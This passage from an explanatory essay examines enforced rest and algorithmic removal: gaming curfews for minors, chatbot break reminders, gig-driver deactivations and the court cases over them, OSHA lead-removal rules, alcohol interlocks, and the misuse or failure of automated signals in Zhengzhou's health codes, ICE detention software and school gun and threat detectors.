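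Their data contain no ages, however, and most players are adults. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If that share held in this dataset, total playing time would have dropped by only about 6% even if every child had stopped playing. Average playing time per account rose by 7% over the study period, so a modest change in adult habits could have hidden the effect of even a completely successful rule. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a fall among minors, though they think it more likely that the policy was ineffective. The data also come mainly from small developers, which may enforce the limits less strictly than Tencent and may have gained players from Tencent's games.

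Studies that do separate children from adults have found that the 2021 limits reduced play. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) used a national survey to compare minors with adults before and after the change, and found a sharp drop in minors' gaming and internet use. An earlier draft put the fall in internet use at 56 minutes a day. It also cites reports that about a third of minors got round the login checks with a parent's account.

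Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 pupils with an average age of just under 11. The pupils' reported play fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day, and the researchers put compliance at 93.6%. But 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, and the law normally allows three. The researchers note that the answers may include offline games, which the law doesn't cover. Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, adds that these children were already under the 2019 limits, so the drop reflects a tightening of the limits rather than the effect of having limits at all. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* cites figures in which the share of minors who played for less than three hours a week rose from 68% in 2021 to 75% in 2022, which leaves about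 a quarter at or above the legal maximum.

The block on play worked in part, but its expected benefits are harder to find. Wang found no detectable improvement in school results and no clear increase in study time, and there were some signs of worse mental well-being. Minors probably spent some of the freed time on other screens, since they tended to turn to short videos once they could no longer play. Similarly, truck drivers kept to their hours under the mandate, but the crashes continued. A system can enforce a limit and still fail to reduce harm if the activity it blocks was not the main cause.

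### A reminder every three hours

Lawmakers have begun to require break reminders in companion chatbots, which are AI services that act as a friend, partner or invented character. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. They must do this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation.

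China's rules on human-like AI interaction services have been in force since 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft set a shorter interval and applied it to adults as well as children. It would have required providers to show a pop-up or similar prompt to pause after two hours of continuous use.

Users can close either prompt and type the next message, so neither is enforced rest. Both are like the drowsiness warnings that European law requires in cars. Character.AI went further in late 2025 by blocking users under 18. It first capped their open-ended chat at two hours a day, then closed it to them entirely by 25 November. The daily cap was enforced rest because it lifted automatically the next day, while the closure was removal from a role until the user turned 18.

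The truck alarm cut fatigue events by two thirds without forcing anyone to stop, but that figure is a poor guide to what three-hour notices will achieve. The alarm sounded because the driver's eyes had closed, and he risked crashing if he ignored it. A three-hour notice appears whether a teenager is practising French or hasn't slept, and in either case the teenager has little reason to heed it if the conversation is going well.

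When the notice appears also depends on what counts as a continuing conversation. If a service restarts the count after a ten-minute pause, a 15-year-old who stops for dinner and a shower could talk to a chatbot all evening without seeing the notice. She could also switch to another service, as a ride-hailing driver switches to another app, or log in with a parent's account. California's rule applies only if the operator knows that she is a minor.

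A compulsory break would be harder to ignore, but it could cut off a user just as she begins to describe abuse or thoughts of suicide. Games curfews mostly lack this danger, whereas some people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. Under the cost rule, the interruption is a harm of the break itself, and it may be large. A service that imposes breaks would need to let such a conversation continue, or at least put the user in touch with a person before it ends.

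### Who pays for the rest

People evade enforced rest more when they have to pay for it themselves. Let w be the pay a driver gains by skipping a rest, q the probability that someone catches him, and F the penalty if they do. On average, skipping the rest pays when

w > q × F

For the trucker who loses $37 a day, w is 37. If an inspector checks his log on one day in a hundred, q is 0.01, and the penalty would have to exceed $3,700 to make the extra hour unprofitable. An electronic log makes false entries harder to hide during an inspection, but it doesn't make inspections more frequent. Speeding is even worse for the regulator, because it recovers the same $37 and never appears as an hours violation.

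Constant monitoring can bring q close to 1, but it doesn't change w. The driver still wants the money, so he has a reason to look for ways to evade the monitor, such as a second app or a different pair of sunglasses. Paying him for the rest period reduces w directly, which gives him much less reason to evade the monitor.

Paying drivers while they are stood down needn't be expensive for a firm whose drivers are mostly alert. In its third stage, the Australian fleet had 1.3 confirmed events per 1,000 hours of driving. If the company had stood a driver down after each event and paid him for another five hours, it would have paid for 6.5 idle hours per 1,000 driven, adding about 0.65% to drivers' wages. Relief drivers and late deliveries would add to that cost. At the silent stage's rate of 56 events per 1,000 hours, promising this pay would have added up to 28% to wages, so a firm would be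 wise to start with the alarms and make the promise once the rate has fallen.

When the employer pays for enforced rest, the employer, rather than the driver, is tempted to evade it. A dispatcher with a late load may let a driver continue because the driver sounded fine on the phone. Evasion is riskier when the dispatcher doesn't control the record of each event, because a court could ask for that record after a crash.

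Nobody pays self-employed drivers to rest. An owner-operator who stops loses income and may also lose the customer, and a ride-hailing driver who is locked out of the app for eight hours still owes the week's payment on his car. Making warehouses pay owner-operators for the hours they keep them waiting may be the most useful change for this group, since they could then afford to stop when they reach their 11-hour driving limit.

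## Removal from a role

Ride-hailing and delivery companies use "deactivation" to mean both suspending a driver's account during an investigation and banning the driver permanently. A driver whose account is wrongly closed loses income until somebody reopens it, whereas an eight-hour lockout ends automatically.

### How an account closes

One common trigger is a failed identity check, in which the app asks for a selfie and software compares it with the photo on the account. Uber Eats removed Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, in 2021 after repeated mismatches. He brought a discrimination claim with support from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, and the company paid him a settlement in 2024.

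*Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) describes a fraud rule that compares the number of cancelled rides for which a driver collected a fee with the number of rides the driver completed in the same period. Some drivers provoke cancellations to collect the fees, but a driver who waits outside a railway station, where passengers often change their minds, might have the same ratio without doing so.

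Customers supply the other signals. The company can close an account because of a low average rating or a single complaint of dangerous driving or harassment. Since a complaint is one person's word rather than an instrument's measurement, the company must decide whom to believe.

Workers often learn little about why they were removed. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told three of the four drivers in one Amsterdam case that it had deactivated them for fraud, but not what they had done. It told all four that the decision was final.

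Reinstatement times vary widely. Uber says its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, but an Australian courier who had to go to a tribunal waited 276 days for an order in his favour.

A longer wait for review also means that a suspension needs stronger evidence. Suppose a suspended driver loses $100 a day, and leaving a dishonest driver at work would cost others $2,000. If someone reviews the case within two days, a wrongful suspension costs $200, and the cost rule gives a threshold of 200/2,200, or about 0.09. If the review takes 276 days, a wrongful suspension costs $27,600 and the threshold rises to about 0.93. Evidence that justifies a two-day suspension may therefore be too weak to justify one that lasts 276 days.

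### How many suspensions are mistakes

Nobody outside the companies reliably knows how often they reverse a suspension. *The Gig Trap*, a 2025 Human Rights Watch report, gives one of the few figures. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas. Forty had been deactivated, and nearly half of those said the company later cleared them. The sample is small and not random, and workers with a grievance may be more willing to respond. The companies could check the figure against their own records.

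Tribunal decisions are better documented but even less useful for estimating the overall rate, because they leave out suspensions that nobody took to a tribunal and disputes that were settled or dropped. Between September 2025 and May 2026, Australia's Fair Work Commission ruled in favour of platform workers in at least nine deactivation cases. It has also rejected several.

Even a complete record of appeals would not show what share of suspensions are wrong. If a company suspends 1,000 drivers, 200 appeal and 100 succeed, it has reversed half of the suspensions that were appealed but only a tenth of the total. The 800 who didn't appeal may include cheats who knew they had no case and honest drivers who had already found other work. To measure the error rate, the company would have to have someone properly investigate a random sample of all its suspensions.

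### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Drivers from London took disputes about their Uber accounts to a Dutch court because the company's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. They relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision.

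On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases, two against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. One case concerned the deactivation of three drivers in Britain and one in Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Uber argued that people had made the decisions. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of its risk team then examined each case. Internal protocols required them to look beyond the software's output for facts that would confirm or rule out fraud. A lower court had accepted this as meaningful human involvement in 2021.

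The appeal court did not accept that Uber's staff had meaningfully reviewed the decisions to block three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced the outcome, and nothing showed that they had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Uber could point to no cases in which its risk team in Kraków had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court concluded that the review had been little more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation that Fountain Court Chambers (2023) quotes. Jacob Turner, who wrote the Fountain Court summary, had advised the drivers' lawyer.

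The other driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The court thought this made real human involvement plausible enough. An interview gives a driver the chance to supply a fact the software lacks, such as why so many passengers cancelled on him, though it doesn't prove that the interviewer was willing to change her mind.

The Ola case concerned information about several automated processes, including a "fraud probability score" for each driver. Both companies claimed that explaining their systems would reveal trade secrets and help people cheat. The court ruled that this did not justify withholding everything, because the companies could disclose part of the information. They had to give the factors behind a decision and their relative weight in general terms, with enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons.

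In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) pointed out that the court read the right to an explanation as covering only fully automated decisions. A driver may therefore have no right to learn how a score works if a person relies heavily on it but makes the final decision. The interviewed driver was in roughly this position, and his request for information also failed. Austria's data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020, and Metikoš prefers that reading.

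The order required Uber to explain the deactivations but not to reopen the accounts. In a separate case, an Amsterdam court had ordered Uber to reinstate drivers in April 2021, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), but that was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant doesn't contest the case.

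Uber did not fully comply with the 2023 order either. That October, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had told two of the drivers nothing about the automated flags that started their cases. Uber had mainly sent more details of the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU. The €584,000 penalty covered 146 days of delay at €4,000 a day, and the judge refused to cap it.

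Uber had disclosed enough to a third driver by explaining its cancellation-fee rule and the three quantities it used. He also wanted to know the ratio at which the rule would flag him, but the judge let Uber keep that secret, accepting that publication would make it "childishly easy" to cheat while staying just below the threshold. This distinction is sensible because the driver could dispute the counts and explain the cancellations without knowing the exact threshold, though he could not tell whether Uber had set it unreasonably low.

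The largest sanction was a fine of almost €825 million, which the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026 for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, the authority found that no human was involved when Uber suspended accounts for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently closed them for low ratings.

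Uber denies it ever automated permanent deactivations and is appealing. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 people in Europe over low ratings in 2021, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That figure covers only low ratings in one year, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority hasn't published a total, but it says Uber has since stopped the practice, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The newer EU Platform Work Directive bans firing by algorithm outright, as Human Rights Watch notes.

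### Twenty thumbs down in Canberra

Under Australian legislation passed in 2024, the Fair Work Commission can order a company to reopen a platform worker's account and restore lost pay. Its decision depends partly on whether the company followed a code on warning workers and hearing their side before deactivating their accounts.

Umair Ayyub had made more than 5,800 deliveries for Uber Eats in Canberra when the company deactivated him in July 2025. He had failed to keep a satisfaction rating of 85%. Uber Eats had introduced this requirement in late 2024 but didn't tell him about it until February 2025. He lost his case in January 2026 but won on appeal in April, when a three-member bench ordered Uber Eats to reactivate him. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* gives a detailed account.

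Customers and merchants rated deliveries with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and only 7.2% of deliveries received any rating. A hundred ratings therefore represented nearly 1,400 deliveries. Of Ayyub's last hundred ratings before the preliminary notice of deactivation, 20 were negative, nine of them without an explanation. Leaving those nine out would have raised his score from 80% to about 88%.

Uber Eats also applied the 85% requirement separately to a courier's last ten rated trips, without ever disclosing it. Two thumbs down in ten trips are enough to fail, and a sample that small is so noisy that a good courier fails regularly. If a courier satisfies 88% of the people who rate him and each rating is independent, he would still fall below 85% in about one in seven sets of 100 ratings and about one in three sets of ten.

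Software ran the whole process up to the preliminary notice. Reviewers in the Philippines or India then read Ayyub's reply, but they could consider only five prescribed matters, which did not include his explanations about parking, traffic and deliveries to blocks of flats. The bench held that the code required the company to weigh the relevant considerations, "a judgment which would need to be made by a human actor". Uber Eats, like Uber in Kraków, had employed human reviewers, but its instructions stopped them from using facts that might have changed the result.

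Uber Eats decided on 3 June to deactivate his account and told him on 8 July. The bench found this too slow, especially because the same system had acted quickly at every earlier stage.

A company can't avoid paying a worker for lost work by reopening their account once they complain. Uber deactivated Mohammad Shareef Hotak's account in April 2025. According to *Fair Work Commission orders lost pay in landmark victory* (2025), a statement from the TWU, the union that ran his case, passengers had assaulted him after he told them to stop using drugs in his car. After he applied to the Fair Work Commission, Uber reactivated his account and argued that there was nothing left to decide. In *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), the Commission's bench disagreed and told the parties to work out what Uber owed him. If reopening an account settled the matter, a company could wait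 to see who complained and reopen only those accounts, without paying anyone for lost work.

Compensation for pay lost during a suspension can be modest. One Uber driver received A$10,609.53, or about A$44 a day, for a suspension that lasted from November 2025 to July 2026, according to Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026). He had also been driving for DiDi, and a tribunal that restores lost pay considers the worker's overall loss.

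Many workers won their cases because of faults in the company's procedure. In May 2026 the Commission ordered Uber to reinstate a driver accused of dangerous driving because Uber had told him too little about the allegations and hadn't investigated them properly (Sadler, 2026, *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving*). The order doesn't establish that he drove safely. A count of reversals therefore includes both workers who did nothing wrong and workers who may have done what they were accused of but whose company handled the accusation badly. Some drivers have lost, including one whom passengers had reported for substance abuse and another with three complaints about his driving.

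### Removal with full pay

American factories have removed workers from their jobs based on measurements since the late 1970s. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a lead standard that covers people who make batteries, melt scrap or strip old paint. Lead builds up in their blood and can damage the nerves and kidneys. When a worker's blood lead level is too high, the employer must move the worker away from significant lead exposure.

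The federal values are in micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, which is nearly the same as per decilitre.

| Industry | Removal | Return |
|---|---|---|
| General industry | 60 or more, confirmed by a second test, or an average of 50 or more | Two tests in a row at 40 or below |
| Construction | 50 or more, confirmed by a second test | Two tests in a row at 40 or below |

In general industry, the average covers the last three tests or all tests in the past six months, whichever period is longer. It doesn't trigger removal if the latest test is at 40 or below. After a high result, the employer must arrange a second test within two weeks. While the worker is away, the employer tests his blood at least monthly, so he doesn't have to persuade anyone to review his case.

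For up to 18 months, the worker keeps his earnings, seniority and other employment rights as if he had stayed in his job. The employer can move him to other work away from the lead. OSHA included this protection because workers would otherwise avoid blood tests that might cost them their wages. The mining employees who feared "get tired and get fired" had the same worry, but the design of their headbands did not protect their pay.

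A doctor can also recommend removal for a medical condition that makes lead more dangerous to a particular worker. The employer chooses the first doctor. If the worker disagrees with the findings, he can choose a second at the employer's expense, provided he acts within 15 days. If the two doctors can't agree, they choose a third, whose findings the employer must follow unless the employer and worker agree to follow one of the others.

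A threshold can be poorly set even when the measurement is accurate. The federal removal levels date from 1978 for general industry and 1993 for construction, and doctors now recognise harm well below them. California lowered its own levels in 2025, to 30 for removal and below 15 for return. Employers can also manipulate the measurement by using chelating agents, drugs that draw lead out of the blood, to keep exposed workers under the limit. OSHA therefore bans giving these drugs as a preventive measure.

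### What software could borrow from the lead rules

Most of the safeguards in the lead standard can be used without a blood test. A delivery company could confirm a flag with a separate check within two weeks and reopen the account if it missed the deadline. It could let the worker choose a second reviewer, perhaps from a union, and have the two reviewers appoint a third if they disagreed. It could also move the worker to other work instead of removing him. A driver accused of being rude to passengers could deliver parcels during the investigation, though this would be a poor idea if the complaint were about his driving.

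Pay is harder to copy because the reason for removal differs. A battery worker absorbed the lead at his employer's factory, so it is fair for the employer to pay him. A company will reasonably object to paying someone who has stolen from it, but it could promise to pay the lost earnings of everyone it later clears. If it suspends 1,000 drivers for seven days each, clears 300 and owes them $120 a day, the promise costs $252,000. Cutting the review to two days would reduce that to $72,000, so the company would gain from reviewing cases quickly. In most places, the driver now bears the whole cost of the delay.

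The return rule depends much more on having an objective measurement. Blood lead falls once exposure stops, and a laboratory can measure when it reaches 40. A suspended driver's fraud score can't fall in the same way, because the driver makes no trips that could lower it, and a harassment complaint doesn't fade at all. For these removals, a company would have to set a different return condition, such as a finding that the accusation was unproven, a completed course or a fixed date.

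Publishing the exact limit also works better for lead than for Uber cancellations. A worker who knows that the lead limit is 60 can wash more carefully or ask for a better respirator, which is what the regulator wants. A driver who knows Uber's exact cancellation ratio may drive more honestly, or may cheat as much as the limit allows. A second check is also more useful for lead, because two laboratories testing the same blood are measuring a physical quantity, while two fraud models trained on the same past decisions may agree only because they learned the same mistake. In fraud cases, a person who gathers new facts is therefore more valuable than a second model.

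### A removal repeated at every start

After a drink-driving conviction, a court or licensing authority may restrict a driver to cars with an alcohol ignition interlock, which in effect bars him from driving until he passes a breath test at each start. He blows into a tube, and the car won't start if his breath alcohol is above a set point, commonly about 0.02 in the United States, a quarter of the legal limit.

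A false positive on an ignition interlock causes only a short delay if the driver can rinse his mouth, wait a few minutes and blow again. The device also requires further tests during the drive, because a sober friend could have taken the first one for him. If he fails a later test, the device records the failure and may sound the horn, but it does not shut off the engine while the car is moving.

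The best evidence on whether interlocks work comes from Maryland. Beck, Rauch and colleagues (1999) randomly assigned 1,387 drivers with several alcohol offences to an interlock programme or the usual treatment. In the first year, 2.4% of the interlock group committed an alcohol-related traffic offence, compared with 6.7% of the others. Elder, Voas and colleagues (2011) reviewed 15 studies and found a similar effect, with a median of 67% fewer re-arrests while the device was fitted. Most of those studies weren't randomised, and drivers who agree to an interlock may be more careful than those who refuse one.

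After the ignition interlock was removed, re-arrest rates in the studies that Elder and colleagues reviewed returned to about those of drivers who had never had one. A 2004 Cochrane review by Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy likewise found no evidence of a lasting effect. The year with the device was still worthwhile because it prevented offences, but the device does not address why the driver drinks.

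Workers removed from a job because of high blood lead return once the level has fallen far enough, whereas many orders requiring a driver to use an alcohol interlock end on a fixed date. Some American states now keep the interlock in the car until its log has been free of failed tests for several months. A clean log is better evidence that the driver no longer needs the device than the end of a fixed term, although a heavy drinker may produce one by using someone else's car.

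Officials can also use the interlock's log to identify drivers who need help. Florida sends interlock drivers with repeated violations to alcohol treatment. Voas, Tippetts and colleagues (2016) compared drivers who received treatment with similar offenders who did not, and found that the treated group reoffended 32% less after the device was removed. They matched the groups instead of assigning them at random, so some of the difference may reflect who entered treatment. Still, the interlock alone has not produced a lasting reduction like this, which came from using failed tests to decide on treatment as well as to keep the car from starting.

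## Containment on an automated signal

Software usually confines people indirectly. It produces a signal, such as a colour on a phone or a recommendation on an officer's screen, and a series of people act on it, ending with someone who blocks a journey or holds a person in a cell overnight. In principle, any of them could stop a mistake. Somebody had that chance in each of the cases below, which come from China's pandemic controls, American immigration detention and American schools.

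### Red codes in Zhengzhou

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people in China had to show or scan a health code, a coloured square in a phone app, to enter stations, shops and offices. Local governments set the colour from test results, travel records and lists of contacts. A green code let the holder in, while a red code shut them out of public places and services. According to Sixth Tone, red codes were only for people with the virus and their close contacts.

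The guard at the door checked only the colour. This made the system quick enough for Zhengzhou, Henan province's capital of more than 12 million people, and kept medical details private. But the guard couldn't tell a sick traveller from a healthy one whom someone had marked red for another reason.

In April 2022 several small rural banks in Henan stopped letting customers withdraw their savings, and hundreds of depositors travelled to Zhengzhou to demand their money. Luo (2022) reported in *Fortune* that some of them said their green codes turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that others arrived with a green code and lost it after someone identified them as depositors with a grievance.

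The city's Communist Party discipline inspectors later counted 1,317 depositors with red codes, 446 in Zhengzhou and 871 elsewhere. The codes therefore kept people from setting out as well as stopping those who had arrived.

Feng Xianbin, a senior official of the city party's politics and law commission, made the decision with an official from the epidemic authority, according to Caixin Global (2022). Both held high posts in the city's epidemic command. The journalist Phoebe Zhang reported that the people responsible were in charge of "social control" there. Three others carried out the order. Caixin Global describes one of the five as an executive of a big data company.

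This is purpose drift, in which people use a system for an aim other than the one that justified building it. The app correctly displayed the colour that officials had chosen, and guards treated a depositor as they would have treated someone with the virus. A more accurate virus test would not have prevented this, because the officials weren't trying to detect infections.

Containment systems are especially open to this kind of misuse because a checkpoint at every door, linked to every phone, can hold back any group of people that someone can list by name. A speed limiter on a lorry, by comparison, can do little except limit the lorry's speed.

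The inspectors announced the punishments on 22 June, a week after Luo's report. Two days later, a National Health Commission official said that local governments must never change codes for reasons unrelated to the epidemic, according to Global Times' *Changing people's health codes for reasons other than epidemic control forbidden* (2022). Some depositors' codes turned red again in July, and Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* did not identify a cause. It may have been a new order or a database error, but neither the depositors nor the guards could tell which.

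Punishments and bans rely on deterrence. Software that accepted a red code only with a positive test or a contact record attached would have been safer. Officials would then have had to forge 1,317 records, and an auditor could have checked them against the laboratories' records. China dropped most health code checks in December 2022, before it was clear whether the ban would work.

### A tool that could not recommend release

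Officials in Zhengzhou changed the result for particular people, while US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed which results its software could give to anyone. When ICE arrests someone the government wants to deport, the law often lets an officer choose between detention and release until an immigration court decides the case, as long as the officer considers each person individually. The officer may release someone who poses no danger and is likely to appear in court.

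Since 2012, ICE has used the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain someone. In *Punishing with Impunity*, Koulish and Evans (2022) explain that it was meant to curb detention by tying it to danger and flight risk.

An officer enters facts about the person, such as criminal record and family ties. The program scores danger to the public and flight risk separately, assigns a level to each, and weighs them against vulnerabilities such as poor health. It then makes a recommendation, which an ICE supervisor may reject. At first, the program could recommend detention, release on bond or release on a promise to appear, or leave the decision to a supervisor.

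For *Manipulating Risk* (2020), Evans and Koulish obtained the scoring rules through freedom-of-information requests and a lawsuit. They found that ICE had told supervisors from the start that they could override the program to follow local policy. To reduce overrides, ICE then changed the points for certain offences and the thresholds between risk levels. As a result, characteristics that had counted as a low risk of danger now counted as a moderate one.

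That made the program agree with its users more often without making it more accurate. An override is useful evidence about a threshold only if someone finds out who was right, for instance by counting how many released people failed to appear in court.

ICE removed the program's option to recommend bond in about 2015 and its option to recommend release on 5 June 2017. At the same time as the second change, ICE made the program refer cases to supervisors two thirds less often. The program then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

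Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions before and after that date. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. The software change probably caused this sudden drop, because ICE made the change overnight and the mix of people it arrested was unlikely to shift so abruptly.

The missing option mattered because, before the change, officers almost never overrode the program's recommendations to detain someone, although they overrode well over half of its recommendations to release. After the change, officers overrode detention recommendations slightly more often, but supervisors also became more likely to overrule the officers.

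ICE had in effect made a policy decision, without announcing it, by removing release from the program's list of possible recommendations. The program still rated some people as a low danger and a low flight risk, but it could no longer recommend releasing them, so a better risk score would not have helped either.

The change was starkest in New York. Hausman had earlier analysed ICE's data on its New York office on behalf of people suing the agency.

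| ICE's New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released | 16% | Under 2% |
| All cases: bond set | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| Low danger and low flight risk: released | 40% | 3% |
| Low danger and low flight risk: bond set | 7% | 1% |

The later period included 322 low-risk cases. At the earlier rates, about 150 of these people would have received release or bond, but only 12 did.

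The software probably doesn't account for all of the fall in New York. It roughly halved releases nationally, while in New York the share of people who received release or bond fell from 29% to under 2%. Part of that fall came before June 2017, since the share had been around 40% in 2013 and 2014. The office seems to have adopted a harsher practice of its own, which the edited program then supported.

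Two detained men, Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui Navarro, brought a class action over that practice in February 2020. ICE denied having any policy against release. It said 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a criminal conviction or pending charges.

In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein was not persuaded that high numbers of arrests with a criminal element explained the sudden fall in releases. Those numbers would have had to rise sharply around 2017, and ICE didn't claim that they had. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that a no-release policy existed, a conclusion he could reach from the release rates alone, without settling how the program worked. He barred the office from using stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017.

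Detainees could also ask an immigration judge for bond, but often only after weeks or months. The plaintiffs said that judges granted bond to about 40% of those who had a hearing. That rate is at best a rough guide to ICE's mistakes, because a judge may hear evidence that the arresting officer did not have.

The court's order changed little. The plaintiffs' lawyers later accused ICE of continuing to use the altered program, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. In 2022 the two sides settled. ICE still denied that the policy had existed, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022), but agreed to consider release in every covered case, train its officers and have them record their reasons.

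Over the next three years, the New York office released 0.8% of people and set bond for another 0.4%, according to Newsday. An officer can fill in a form about each person and still detain nearly all of them. In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. He ordered the agency to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for each day it failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

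The federal government has since claimed that the law requires it to detain anyone who entered the country illegally, however long ago. In 2026 the federal appeals court for New York rejected this reading, but two others have accepted it, according to CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*. Where courts accept it, officers do not decide whether to detain these people, so a risk score cannot affect the outcome.

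### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with three friends for a lift home after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. Software from Omnilert, which searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged the bag as a possible firearm. According to the students' lawsuit, described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the alert had a confidence rating of 90%, and Omnilert's monitoring team approved it before sending it on.

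According to a timeline published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police officer assigned to school safety had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's own police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

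At least six police cars came. Many of the officers had drawn their guns. They made all four boys kneel, put them in handcuffs and searched them, but found no gun.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false positives, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. So a 90% confidence rating didn't mean a 90% chance of a gun.

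A 1% chance of a gun easily justifies a minute of a safety official's time. Under the cost rule, it justifies sending armed officers to confront teenagers only if missing a gun is more than 99 times as bad as a needless confrontation, and some people would say that it is. Nobody needed to settle that question at Kenwood, because three people had already recognised a bag of crisps, so the chance of a gun was close to zero.

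The police acted on the picture from the original alert, which reached them without the cancellation. The lawsuit alleges that the principal opened the alert, took a screenshot and sent it to the school's officer, who forwarded it. School officials say the principal didn't know about the cancellation, but the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that she overrode it (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*). The lawsuit also alleges that the officers who responded had the picture and didn't examine it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these claims.

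Whoever is to blame, the alert system had an obvious gap. It sent alerts to administrators who had no part in reviewing them, only to keep them informed. Cancelling an alert ended the process in the software, but those administrators could still call someone about it.

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that the superintendent at the time defended the program because it had got people to look, as intended. That is a fair defence of the alert, but the safety of such a system also depends on what happens after people look.

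Even a rare failure at that stage matters if there are many alerts. Engel claims that the county has 12 false positives a day, which would be 2,160 in a 180-day school year. If one in a thousand reached the police after staff had cancelled it, officers would respond to a nonexistent gun about twice a year.

The inspector general also looked for racial bias in the system, because all four students are Black, and found no evidence of it. The district accepted the report's recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November 2025, according to The Baltimore Banner. The students sued in November 2026, seeking damages and an order to stop the district from using Omnilert until the district improves its training and procedures. Omnilert has apologised to them and says a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The district still uses the system in all its schools, according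 to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

Training relies on a principal remembering the right procedure when she believes a student has a gun. The software could mark the image as cancelled for everyone who opens it, and a police dispatcher could call the safety office before sending officers. At Kenwood, 15 minutes passed between the cancellation and the dispatch, which happened at 7:21 according to the lawsuit.

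### A joke in Tennessee

Schools also scan what students write. In 2025 the Associated Press reported on a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose school used Gaggle, a program that searches students' school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans.

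Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school.

Unlike the gun detector, the program had identified its input correctly, because the message did mention killing people. The mistake was to treat the message as a plan. An adult who read the whole conversation and spoke to the girl could probably have recognised an offensive joke within minutes. But a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately, which gives staff a strong reason to report a message before investigating it.

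Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that the school hadn't used the program as he intended, which was to find problems before they needed the police. The girl's family sued the school system.

The Associated Press also reported that school officials in Lawrence, Kansas, dismissed almost two thirds of about 1,200 incidents that Gaggle flagged over ten months. In Polk County, Florida, it reported that nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospital admissions, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those admissions may have saved a child's life and others may have resulted from a misunderstanding, but the figure doesn't show how many of each there were.

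### Who could have stopped it

The guards in Zhengzhou couldn't have recognised the abuse, because a red code didn't show why it was red. The people who changed the codes knew the reason, but they were following orders from senior officials.

ICE officers could see each person's file and had the formal power to recommend release, but they answered to supervisors who might overrule them. Hausman suggests that this lack of independence may explain why officers rarely departed from a recommendation to detain. An officer who did so also could not have cited the program's recommendation to justify the release if the person later disappeared.

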